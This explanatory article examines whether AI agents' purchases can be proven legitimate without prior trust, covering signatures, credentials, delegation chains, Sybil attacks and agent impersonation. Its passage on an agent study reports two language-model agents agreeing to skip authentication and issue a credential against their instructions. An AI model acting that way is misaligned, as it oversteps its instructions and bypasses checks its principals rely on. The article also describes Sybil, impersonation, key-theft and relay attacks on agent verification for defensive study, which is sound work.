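# Can an AI agent's action be shown to be legitimate without prior trust or a central intermediary?

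## What it means for an agent's action to be legitimate

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases, and the other party may be an agent too. When someone receives an order or a payment from an agent they have never dealt with, they have to decide whether to accept it. Engineers call the receiver the verifier.

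Companies have usually settled such questions with contracts, credit checks and phone calls, or by dealing through a bank or platform that both sides already use. Engineers are now asking whether cryptographic proof could replace these methods, but they have not agreed on an answer. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, treats as open the question of who or what is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction, and how anyone would confirm it.

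Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs a regulated component and its usual suppliers have run out. It finds a supplier in another country that has stock, and orders 400 components from that supplier's agent at €30 each. The total is €12,000, which is within the €15,000 spending limit the manufacturer set for its agent. Neither the agents nor their companies have dealt with each other before. The supplier's agent checks its inventory and confirms the order, and the manufacturer's agent checks its budget and pays. But the component is not approved for the market where the manufacturer will sell the finished product. The order therefore breaks the manufacturer's purchasing policy and the law of that market, even though it passed every check that either side ran.

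The purchase, whose figures are invented, is based on a supply-chain failure in *From Distributed Intelligence to Verifiable Responsibility*, a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery by Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson, the investor David Attermann, and Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's TCP/IP protocols. In their version, compliance staff find the violation during an audit, when the parts are already in transit and the factory has made commitments that depend on them. They write that the systems could coordinate execution "but not legitimacy".

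### The claim that legitimacy can be verified

Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf note that AI systems now run across many devices, companies and countries, while the methods for deciding whom to trust still operate inside single organisations. Those methods depend on one authoritative point of decision, stable relationships between the parties, and time to refer a doubtful case to a person. Agents remove these conditions, they argue, because they act continuously, with changing counterparties, and across legal borders. Checking an action afterwards is too late, as it was for the components. If nothing replaces the old methods, they expect that either dominant platforms will mediate everyone's dealings or firms will retreat into closed systems whose agents cannot work with outsiders.

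The three authors also draw on the history of the internet. Routing let a sender reach any address without knowing the path, and cloud computing let developers run programs without managing servers. Each time, infrastructure took over coordination that people used to do by hand. They expect infrastructure to also handle the question of whether one system should accept another's action.

The argument from speed is weaker than the one from borders. Speed rules out a human reviewer but not a central computer, since card networks already approve payments centrally while the customer waits at the till. A faster central computer would not settle who should run it when the parties are in different jurisdictions, or how much power its operator would gain, and the case against a central intermediary rests mostly on that concern about concentrated power. The paper also dismisses prearranged agreements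 and central adjudication, which its argument does not require. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, includes named arbitrators and cancellation periods among its controls for high-value commitments, though it concedes that they work only at human speed. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* also calls for a dispute-resolution layer alongside payment, identity and agreement, but the association has an interest in that conclusion because it provides dispute-resolution services.

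In place of central trust, Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf propose that every interaction between agents should carry machine-checkable evidence of five properties:

1. Actor identity. The verifier can establish which agent is acting. The identity persists from one dealing to the next and holds across organisations, and it does not depend on a single identity provider.
2. Delegated authority. The verifier can follow the chain of permissions from a principal to the agent (the delegation chain) and confirm that its limits are valid at the moment of action. For the purchase, this would be evidence that the manufacturer lets this agent spend up to €15,000.
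3. Attestation of the execution environment. Signed evidence shows that an approved model version or runtime produced the action, and that nobody has swapped in modified software.
4. Policy compliance. The verifier can check, before accepting, that the action follows the applicable company policies and regulations.
5. Attribution. A verifiable trail links the action to a responsible principal, so that somebody can be made to put things right or pay.

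Only the fourth would certainly have stopped the purchase. The buyer's agent was genuine and within its budget, its software could have been the approved version, and even a perfect trail would only have recorded the unlawful order. The paper adds that agents first need a shared machine-readable vocabulary for what they have agreed and what counts as fulfilling it. If the supplier's catalogue and the buyer's policy define "approved component" differently, a proof of compliance establishes little.

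Other designers have arrived at similar lists. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents from different organisations, has five "planes": identity, trust, attestation, policy and accountability. It runs the security checks outside the agent's language model, so the result does not depend on how the model behaves. Sharif, in an Internet-Draft (a working proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body), says that protocols designed for human users cannot establish three things about an autonomous action: which agent performed it, whether the agent was authorised, and whether others can independently verify the evidence. So there is some agreement about what a verifier would want to know, but Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf leave open whether it can find out. They present no protocol or experiment, and they describe the five properties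 as independent of any implementation.

Two of them have a professional interest in the answer. Attermann is a venture investor who focuses on this kind of infrastructure. The post still describes Cerf as a Google vice president, but he has left the company after 20 years and is joining the advisory council of a group building an open identity layer for agents, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*.

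### Authentic, authorised, compliant and legitimate

The purchase went wrong because a good answer to one question was mistaken for a good answer to another. Four terms help distinguish the questions.

| Term | Meaning | The purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The order comes from the agent named in it, and nobody has altered it | Yes |
| Authorised | A permission covers the order, and someone entitled to give that permission gave it | Yes: €12,000 is under the €15,000 limit |
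| Compliant | The order is in accordance with the stated rules that apply to it | No: the part lacks approval for the destination market |
| Legitimate | The order is authorised and compliant, under rules and grantors that themselves have a claim to be recognised | No |

Small changes to the order show how the terms differ. If the agent orders 600 components, the total rises to €18,000, and the order is still authentic but no longer authorised. If the agent orders an approved part the day after the manufacturer cancelled the agent's permission, the order may follow every product rule and still lack authority.

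The boundary between authorisation and compliance depends partly on how the principal words the permission. The manufacturer set a sum but did not specify the goods. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a fuller permission, in which a freight agent may be technically able to reroute cargo but has authority to do so only for non-hazardous cargo and only up to $5,000 in contract penalties. Had the manufacturer written "components approved for the destination market, up to €15,000", the order would have been unauthorised as well as non-compliant. Somebody would still have to find out whether the part had that approval.

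Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf use "legitimacy" more narrowly than it is used in the last row of the table. Their infrastructure layer would test whether an action is authorised, attributable, compliant with policy and auditable, but not whether the rules, or the people who granted the authority, deserve recognition. Suppose a regulator had approved the component, but another government disputed that regulator's power over that market. The order would follow a stated rule, but the supplier could still reasonably ask why that rule should count. Some critics doubt that any property of a single interaction could settle that question.

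Legitimacy can also fail on the principal's side. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) sets five conditions for legitimately delegating tasks to an agent: authorisation, a bounded scope, oversight that the user can understand, a real possibility of contesting and stopping what the agent does, and the preservation of people's own ability to supervise and judge. The conditions concern a user and the user's own agent, so they do not transfer directly to two agents meeting as strangers, but they do show that a stranger cannot see everything that makes a delegation legitimate. Mateescu holds that authority cannot legitimately arise from passive use or from blanket acceptance of a platform's terms. If the €15,000 limit was a default setting that nobody at the manufacturer chose, the delegation fails the first condition, but the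 supplier's agent cannot tell, because the signed permission it receives looks the same as a deliberate one.

Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* treats the technical standards as difficult but achievable. It treats the procedural questions as harder, namely where human authority sits once an action has passed through several agents, platforms and tools, and who decides how to divide the responsibility.

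### Hashes, signatures and credentials

Nearly every scheme for supplying these proofs uses three tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint. If the supplier's agent has the true fingerprint of the order for 400 components, it can detect that someone changed the number to 4,000 on the way. But an attacker who can change the order can also compute and send a new fingerprint, so a hash alone does not show who sent the order.

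A digital signature deals with that. The buyer's agent has two mathematically related keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign an order *m*, its software typically computes the hash of *m* and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature *σ*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*). For practical purposes, the result is "true" only if exactly this order was signed with the matching private key. Deriving the private key from the public key is not feasible with known methods on today's computers.

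This check shows only that something with access to the private key signed these exact bytes. It does not show who controls the key, whether that party had permission to place the order, or whether a thief has copied the key. It also does not show that the order is new, because a copy of a valid order passes too. Protocols therefore add a unique number or a time to each message.

A credential connects a key with a fact about its holder. It is a statement that an issuer has signed, for example that the agent with public key *pk* may spend up to €15,000 for this manufacturer until 31 December. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard format called Verifiable Credentials; *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on decentralised identity for agents, cites version 2.0 as a Recommendation of May 2025. The supplier's agent would check such a credential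 in four steps:

- It verifies the issuer's signature on the statement.
- It asks the buyer's agent to sign a fresh random number, which shows that this agent holds the key named in the credential and has not merely copied somebody else's credential.
- It confirms that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not withdrawn it early, which engineers call revocation.
- It decides whether to accept this issuer's word on this kind of fact.

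The first two steps are mathematics, and the third needs up-to-date information. The fourth is a judgement about the issuer, which descriptions of these systems can obscure. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that need to find and check one another. Each advertised skill is a signed credential tied to the agent's own identifier, so the paper concludes that an agent cannot advertise skills it does not hold. Tying credentials to identifiers stops one agent from using another's, but a careless or dishonest issuer can still sign a false statement about the right agent, and that statement will verify just as a true one would.

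The supplier's agent could look for a second credential in which another authority vouches for the issuer, but it would then need a reason to accept that authority. However long the chain grows, it ends at a trust anchor, which is a key, issuer or authority that the verifier accepts without further proof. Web browsers come with a list of trust anchors, which is how they can recognise the site of a shop that the user has never visited.

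More advanced proofs can cover the content of an order as well as its origin. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines this aim precisely and presents it as a falsifiable hypothesis. One party publishes a statement *x*, holds private data *w*, and produces evidence *π* that *x* and *w* together satisfy a relation *R*, without revealing *w*. For the purchase, *x* would be the statement that this €12,000 order falls within the buyer's limit. The private data *w* would include the limit itself, which the manufacturer would rather not show to a supplier that is still quoting prices. The hypothesis is that such a relation can link the principal, the specific request, its context and compliance with a policy. However, somebody has to write *R*, and the proof doesn't establish whether *R* is the right rule or who was entitled to set it.

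### Three readings of "without"

Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf write that their five properties let agents evaluate legitimacy "without relying on pre-established trust relationships or centralized intermediaries". The strength of this claim depends on what "without" excludes, which can be read in three ways.

Under reading (a), the two parties have no prior relationship. The manufacturer and the supplier have signed no contract and exchanged no keys before the order arrives. They may still rely on the same third party, as two strangers do when one pays the other by card.

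Reading (b) is that nobody consults a third party at the moment of action. The supplier's agent already has the keys and rules it needs and decides on its own, much as a border officer can examine a passport without telephoning the country that issued it. This excludes a central intermediary in the strict sense, meaning a third party that both sides must rely on and that can refuse, alter or observe their dealings, but still allows for an issuer who signed the credential last month. However, an agent that consults nobody will not learn that the manufacturer cancelled the permission this morning.

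Reading (c) is that the parties share no trust anchor at all. There is no issuer, registry or authority that both of them accept.

The post clearly supports reading (a), since it says that systems could cooperate at once, with no earlier relationship. Reading (b) fits its goal of runtime decisions without central arbiters. The post does not claim (c). It calls for shared criteria of legitimacy and common methods of verification, opposes a *single* identity provider rather than providers in general, and states that the objective is not to eliminate trust. Tatipamula and Cerf were more explicit in an earlier BLOG@CACM post, *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*. It credits much of the internet's success to neutral bodies such as ICANN, which manages domain names, and calls for neutral registries of agent identifiers.

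This more modest claim fits a distinction that the security technologist Bruce Schneier draws in *AI and Trust* (2025) between interpersonal trust and social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability across a society. Reading (a) removes the need for interpersonal trust, but a supplier that accepts an order because a registry vouches for the buyer's key still relies on social trust.

Reading (c) has a problem when an action's legitimacy depends on authority. A fraudster can generate a new pair of keys, label them with the manufacturer's name, and use them to sign a €15,000 permission for his own agent. Every signature in the chain will verify, so the supplier's agent needs information from outside the exchange about the manufacturer's real key to tell this order from a real one. Otherwise, it has to rely on something like a deposit, which makes the buyer's identity matter less.

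Showing that an action is authentic requires less than showing that it is legitimate. Zhang and Labiod (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, derive an agent's identifier from its public key, so anyone can check that the two match without an issuer's help. This establishes which key is acting, but not who is behind it. Zhang and Labiod therefore keep identity separate from trust and rely on intermediaries, such as the companies that provide the agents, for the latter. Similarly, Schneier (2019) wrote in *Blockchain and Trust* that bitcoin removes certain intermediaries that card payments need, but its users still have to trust bitcoin itself.

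Designers can also replace a common anchor with a prior relationship between organisations. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which issues identities to its agents, and these authorities recognise one another as peers with no common root above them. The organisations have to arrange this recognition beforehand. The manufacturer and the supplier have no such arrangement, so under this design their agents could not verify each other's identities until the two companies made one.

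## Proving which agent is acting

The manufacturer and the supplier have no agreement to recognise each other's certificates. The supplier may want to know whether the agent requesting 400 components has been in touch before, which company is behind it, and whether that company is also ordering under other names. Even without that agreement, a signature is enough for the supplier's agent to recognise a returning agent. The other two questions require information from outside the exchange.

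### A first meeting, step by step

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe a protocol for agents that have never met. Beforehand, the agent's operator creates two key pairs: an operational pair, which the agent uses for everyday signing, and an administrative pair, which the operator keeps for managing the identity. The operator then publishes an identifier and a short document containing both public keys on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In the purchase, the meeting would go as follows:

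1. The buyer's agent presents its identifier.
2. The supplier's agent sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before (a nonce).
3. The buyer's agent puts the nonce and its credentials into one package, signs the package with its operational private key, and sends it back.
4. The supplier's agent looks up the identifier and finds the operational public key in the document.
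5. It checks the signature with that key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It verifies the credentials and accepts only those whose issuers are on its own list of trusted issuers.

The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old answer, but signing it does not commit the agent to a particular order. An attacker between the two agents could pass the challenge on to the real buyer's agent, return its answer, and send a different order. Signing each order separately prevents this. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) calls this per-operation signing and gives every action its own signature, nonce and timestamp.

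Xu and colleagues found that on an Ethereum test network, the delays lasted seconds and the fees stayed below one dollar. They assume that operators and issuers do their work correctly, although their subtitle calls the method "trustless". Their security proof also assumes that the lookup in step 4 returns the right key.

The exchange also does not show that a language model is doing the work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity. Xu and colleagues add a small test task that requires the agent to follow instructions and call specified tools. Passing it shows that the agent can do this now, but not how it will behave later.

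What runs the procedure also matters. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) let language models direct a similar exchange, with separate tools for the cryptography. They ran the procedures within one organisation 100 times per model and the procedure between organisations 10 times. Completion rates varied widely. Some models left out or misspelled fields while passing credentials along, which made the signatures invalid and safely stopped the exchange. In one run, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough and issued a credential, against their instructions. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the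 handling of credentials into conventional code, which would help with any model.

### Where the verifier finds the key

How step 4 works depends on the kind of identifier. The simplest is a hash of the agent's public key, similar to Zhang and Labiod's identifiers. It needs no lookup, because the agent sends the key itself. However, the identifier changes whenever the owner replaces the key. The agent could announce the change in a message signed with the old key, but anyone who stole the old key could sign such a message too.

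A decentralised identifier (DID) points to a document that lists the current keys, so the owner can change the document and keep the identifier. W3C (2022) made DID version 1.0 an official web standard and said that DIDs do not require a centralised registry. Version 1.1, set out in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny and Longley, 2026), was still a candidate for that status in March 2026.

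The standard permits decentralisation, but individual systems differ. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that the Agent Network Protocol keeps its DID documents on centrally managed web servers. Their own prototype used a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia, and neither of the two simulated organisations took part in the ledger. The researchers call the ledger the technical root of trust and the credential issuers the organisational root of trust.

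A company can also publish its agents' keys under its own domain name. This helps the supplier, whose staff may recognise the manufacturer's domain from catalogues or invoices. But a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain and publish keys there, and the fraudster's agents will then pass the same check.

| Identifier | How the verifier gets the key | When the owner replaces the key | What the verifier relies on |
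|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a public key | The agent sends it | The identifier changes | The hash function and the signature method |
| DID | From a ledger or web server | The identifier stays the same | The ledger or server returning the current document |
| Domain name | From the company's website | The name stays the same | The domain name system and the company's control of its site |

Anyone can create a key-derived identifier or a DID without showing who they are. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a draft DID method that makes this visible by using separate identifier types for organisations, agents and self-signed identities. If an agent signs with a key it generated itself, a verifier has no basis to accept its claim to represent the manufacturer. Sharif says this of claims signed with such keys in general, which is too strong. If an agent orders in January and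 pays, and the same key signs another order in March, the supplier has good evidence that the January customer has returned, even if it never learns the customer's name. The supplier lacks this evidence at a first meeting because it has no earlier order to compare with.

The supplier also cannot tell how many other keys the same customer has. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of key pairs in a second.

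### Douceur's theorem

Suppose the components are scarce and the supplier limits each new customer to 100. A manufacturer that wants 400 can pose as four customers by presenting four keys. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, in practice, the participants in a network cannot prevent it on their own.

His model contains "correct" participants, who follow the rules, and "faulty" ones, who may do anything their resources allow. Participants broadcast messages, which always arrive. Public-key cryptography works, so a participant can use the hash of a key as an identity that nobody can forge. Real networks are much less reliable. The result is stronger because the attack succeeds even in conditions that favour the defenders.

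Without a trusted agency, a participant can test identities itself or rely on other participants to vouch for them. To show that they belong to different parties, two identities have to do something together that one party could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computation. In a computational test, the verifier sends a random value *y*, and each identity must find values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined in that order ends in *n* zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single hash.

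Say the supplier allows one minute for a puzzle that a basic server can solve in one minute. Douceur's first lemma states that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities. A buyer with 50 times the computing power of a basic server can therefore pose as 50 customers and claim 5,000 components. If the supplier made the puzzle harder, honest customers with basic servers would fail it.

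The tests must also happen at the same time, by the second lemma. If customers can apply whenever they like, a buyer with one basic server can solve a puzzle each minute under a new name and collect 1,440 names a day. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the verifier can keep asking for pieces of the data it sent, which forces the buyer to keep storing it. But the data has to fill most of each participant's storage, leaving little room for other work.

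Vouching does not solve the problem either. Suppose the supplier accepts any newcomer whom 10 existing customers recommend. By Douceur's third lemma, attackers can add unlimited identities if there are at least as many attackers as required recommendations, or if their combined resources are large enough. For a single attacker and 10 recommendations, the resources of 11 basic servers suffice. The buyer with 50 servers can pass the puzzle under 10 names and then use those names to recommend any number of others.

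The fourth lemma covers an attacker with only a basic server. If 1,000 honest companies test newcomers at different times, the attacker can divide them into groups of 10 and pass the test under a different name with each group. This produces 100 false identities, each with 10 honest recommendations. In general, if there are *C* honest participants and each identity needs *q* recommendations, the attacker can create ⌊*C*/*q*⌋ false identities (the fraction rounded down).

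Douceur concludes that without a "logically centralized authority", Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly identical resources, they all test every identity simultaneously, and the number of recommendations required exceeds the number of faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

The theorem is relevant to the claim by Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf but does not refute it, because a logically central authority can run on many computers and need not take part in each transaction. It could have signed the buyer's credential last month, as reading (b) allows. But it must make sure that no party receives two credentials. If the supplier accepts two issuers that do not compare their records, one company can get a credential from each and count as two customers. The authority can also be easy to overlook. Douceur notes that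 systems which identify computers by internet address or domain name implicitly rely on ICANN, and that systems which use keys built into hardware likewise rely on a trusted company.

AI agents already far outnumber the parties behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only around 17,000 human principals, an average of about 88 each. Some of these people may have had good reasons to run many agents, as a large manufacturer would. So the supplier should ration by principal instead of by agent, which requires knowing which principal each agent belongs to.

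### Attempts to do without the authority

**Resource requirements.** A supplier can require computing work, a verified phone number or some other resource for each account. Douceur's first lemma limits this approach, since a requirement that deters an attacker with many resources may exclude an honest customer with few. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computer scientists Laurie and Clayton reached a similar conclusion about using computational puzzles against spam. Spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers, so only puzzles hard enough to burden legitimate senders would deter them. Later work by Gupta and colleagues is more encouraging, because their defences let honest participants use much less of the resource than the attacker does during a heavy attack.

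Attackers may pay less than intended, because one phone number can often support several accounts. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* to set up, then *g* accounts cost *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc* instead of *g*(*K* + *c*), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With numbers at €1, five accounts per number and €0.10 of other costs per account, a supplier might expect 100 false customers to cost an attacker €110, but the attacker can buy 20 numbers and pay €30 in total. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues calculate that the usual estimate overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A low enough cap on accounts per number removes the saving without raising the price for a customer who needs only one account.

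**Proof of personhood.** Other schemes count people, such as "pseudonym parties", where participants prove in person that they are distinct. Holding the parties simultaneously meets Douceur's requirement, because nobody can attend two at once. But the method does not work for software. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that agents have no body to establish that each is unique, and that anyone can duplicate their capabilities at almost no cost.

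Designers can tie each agent to a person or company and count those instead. In *Clear Human Web* (2026), a person vouches for each software client, and an EU member state guarantees that the person is unique. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) requires an identity check on the legal entity behind every agent and a cryptographic proof that the check took place. This makes extra identities harder to obtain, although one person can own several companies. Both designs reintroduce the authority that Douceur called for, whether that is a government or whoever checks the identity.

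**Social networks.** *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses human relationships as the scarce resource. Two participants are linked if the people behind them know each other, trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack, and have exchanged a secret key, for example by phone. An attacker can create any number of false participants, but has to deceive a real person to gain each link to an honest participant, which the paper calls an attack edge.

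Each participant sends out routes that pass through the network for *w* steps, and the participants along each route record the sender's public key. Participants randomly assign an outgoing link to each incoming link, and always forward routes according to that assignment. To check a newcomer, the verifier finds where the newcomer's routes cross its own and asks the participants there whether they recorded the newcomer's key. The newcomer passes if participants confirm the key on at least half of the verifier's routes.

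Routes from false participants can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge, and the fixed rule makes all routes that cross the same edge merge. The merged route can hold at most *w* identities, one for each step. So with *g* attack edges, there is a high probability that an honest verifier will accept at most *g* × *w* false participants.

This bound can allow many false identities because the necessary route length grows roughly with √*n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of honest participants. In a simulated network of a million, it was 1,906 steps. A manufacturer that deceived one honest participant there could pass as up to 1,906 customers, each entitled to 100 components. With 525 attack edges, the bound exceeds a million, so it no longer guarantees that honest participants are in the majority. Yu and colleagues tested up to 2,500 attack edges and found that the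 bound still held for 99.8% of honest participants, but with that many edges it allows about 4.8 million false identities.

SybilGuard is compatible with Douceur, whose model deliberately excludes direct links between participants. It adds information that people gathered outside the system, and it works only if attackers have few links to honest participants and the honest part of the network is well connected. Yu and colleagues tested it on artificial networks because the available data on real ones were too limited. In the purchase example, the manufacturer and the supplier could be strangers, but both would need existing relationships within the same network. Those relationships would have to be between people or companies, because an attacker could automate the deception if agents accepted links from one another.

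### When uniqueness does not matter

The supplier often doesn't need to know whether one buyer is using several identities. Suppose it has plenty of stock, charges everyone the same price, and ships only after receiving €12,000 that the manufacturer cannot reclaim. The supplier then loses nothing if the manufacturer has already bought components under nine other names. Because the components are regulated, the supplier may still have to find out who the manufacturer is, but it can do this without knowing how many other identities the manufacturer has.

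Uniqueness matters again if the supplier rations its stock, offers each new customer a discount or credit, or counts recommendations. It also matters more to the buyer in a prepaid sale, because a seller that took a payment and never delivered can return under a new key, and the buyer's agent will see a seller with no history.

### Unchecked names and stolen keys

Most agents on the web do not yet sign their requests cryptographically. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Services often lack cryptographic identity checks too. In Sharif's survey of more than 1,900 servers that connect language models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, 99.4% had none. Sharif also proposes a framework to fill this gap, so an independent count would be useful.

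Without signatures, a site may rely on the user-agent string, a line of text that a program uses to name itself and that anyone can copy. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that the company sent requests to 698,214 sites under the name of OpenAI's ChatGPT-User agent. The sites let the false agent through in 79.7% of cases and stopped it in 17.8%. They could have detected it because OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the real agent uses. The figure of roughly 80% in Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* comes from this test.

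DataDome, which sells protection against bots, based the 80% figure on visits to web pages. It did not try to forge a signature or make a purchase, so the figure does not show how many sites would accept an order from a false agent. It also reports no comparison with a request from an ordinary browser. Many sites show their public pages to anyone, so they may have let the request through without checking the name. Still, impersonation is common. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* reports that DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of a Meta crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's.

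A supplier that checks every signature is still vulnerable to stolen keys. The risk is greatest with API keys, secret strings that an agent sends with its requests, because anyone who intercepts one can use it. In a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee, cited by Biometric Update, 46% said they still authenticated agents with shared API keys. A private signing key is safer because the agent never sends it, but an intruder on the agent's computer may be able to copy it. Under the design by Xu and colleagues, the operator can then use the administrative key to replace the stolen key and keep the same identifier, but until the operator notices the theft, the thief passes all six steps of the first meeting. An attacker who controls the agent does not need to copy the key, because the agent will sign the attacker's orders.

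## Proving on whose authority it acts

An agent can sign every order with its own key and still have no permission to spend the manufacturer's money. In their ACM post, Tatipamula, Attermann and Cerf therefore want separate evidence that its delegation is valid "at the moment of action". Since the 1990s, computer scientists have worked on a procedure for checking delegation, and most designs for AI agents use some version of it.

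### Checking a delegation chain

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent passes the component order to a sub-agent that handles just this one purchase. The manufacturer has signed a credential that lets the purchasing agent spend up to €15,000. The purchasing agent signs another that lets the sub-agent spend up to €12,000. The sub-agent sends both credentials to the supplier's agent along with the order.

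In general, the verifier receives a chain of credentials c₀, c₁, …, cₙ. Each one names the recipient's public key and states what the recipient may do (its scope) and for how long. The verifier also has a set *R* of trust anchors. It accepts the chain if five conditions hold:

1. The signature on c₀ verifies under its issuer's key, and the signature on each later credential cᵢ₊₁ verifies under the key that cᵢ names.
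2. Authority never grows along the chain: scope(cᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(cᵢ), where ⊆ means "is contained in".
3. Every validity period covers the present.
4. No issuer has revoked its credential.
5. The issuer of c₀ is in *R*.

The verifier then checks that the key in cₙ signed the order and that the order falls within scope(cₙ). Many systems also let an issuer forbid further delegation or limit the length of the chain.

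| Condition | The purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The manufacturer's key signed the first credential and the purchasing agent's key signed the second | Passes |
| Scope | €12,000 is within €15,000 | Passes |
| Time | Both credentials run until 31 December | Passes |
| Revocation | Nobody has withdrawn either credential | Passes, if the supplier can find this out |
| Trust anchor | The supplier has never seen the manufacturer's key | Fails |

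The supplier's agent can check the first three conditions using only the message and a clock. The last one fails because the two companies have no prior relationship. More delegation would not help, because it adds credentials to the bottom of the chain and leaves the gap at the top.

A company registry could fill the gap by signing a statement that this key belongs to the manufacturer. The supplier would then need the registry's key in *R*, which is easier to arrange because one registry covers many companies. The registry has no power to spend the manufacturer's money and so cannot delegate it. Its statement only establishes whose key this is. The supplier can derive the manufacturer's power to spend from a general rule that a company may commit its own funds. The supplier still has to know who may sign for the company. Organisational credentials from GLEIF, the foundation behind a global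 system of company identifiers, are meant to show this.

### What the scope check misses

The scope condition compares each credential with the one above it, but it does not add up the amounts delegated or spent. The purchasing agent could give two sub-agents €12,000 each. Both credentials are within the €15,000 limit, but together the sub-agents can spend €24,000. A single sub-agent could also send the same credential to two suppliers, and each would see a valid chain.

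The purchasing agent can avoid this by dividing its budget into shares that add up to €15,000, and by naming one supplier and one order in each credential. If the manufacturer does not want to rely on its agent to do this correctly, it needs a running total that every order must update. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called Bounded Agents that keeps a session history and a budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The manufacturer could run such a counter itself, so this does not require a central intermediary, but each supplier would have to check the counter before accepting an order.

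The condition also requires scopes that software can compare. Software can easily compare amounts of money, but it has much more difficulty determining whether "parts for the autumn production run" is contained in "components approved for the destination market". South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into structured rules, which the user then reviews and conventional software enforces. They consider natural language too ambiguous to be the only control. They also recommend starting with limits on resources, such as which accounts or databases the agent can reach, because software can enforce these even if somebody tricks the language model.

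This would let the manufacturer restrict its agent to one bank account and a list of catalogues. It would not settle whether a particular part is approved unless somebody maintains a list of approved parts that the rule can refer to. The agent could ask a person to confirm every doubtful order, but South and colleagues point out that users who see too many requests start granting them without proper review.

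### Starting from the verifier's own policy

In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) objected to certificates that only connect keys with names. A program that received a signed purchase order had to extract the signer's name from the certificate, look up what that person was allowed to do, and decide whether the certifier was entitled to vouch for such actions. The certificate systems of the time left this work to each application, although certificates were supposed to help determine whether the order was authorized.

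The PolicyMaker system attaches permissions directly to keys. A company could authorise a key to sign purchase orders for up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. The recipient does not need to know who holds the keys or what positions they have. To decide on a request, PolicyMaker looks for a chain of authorisations from the recipient's policy to the requesting key and checks the conditions attached to each link.

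Blaze and colleagues did not want a single worldwide hierarchy of certifying authorities because it would often force competitors into unreasonable trust relationships. In PolicyMaker, each verifier chooses its own authorities and can accept some of them only for small transactions, so *R* in the algorithm can depend on the amount. A supplier might accept a €500 order from a buyer vouched for by an issuer it barely knows, and require an issuer it trusts more for a €12,000 order. But the supplier needs a policy that leads to the buyer's key, and it has none for a complete stranger whose issuers it doesn't know.

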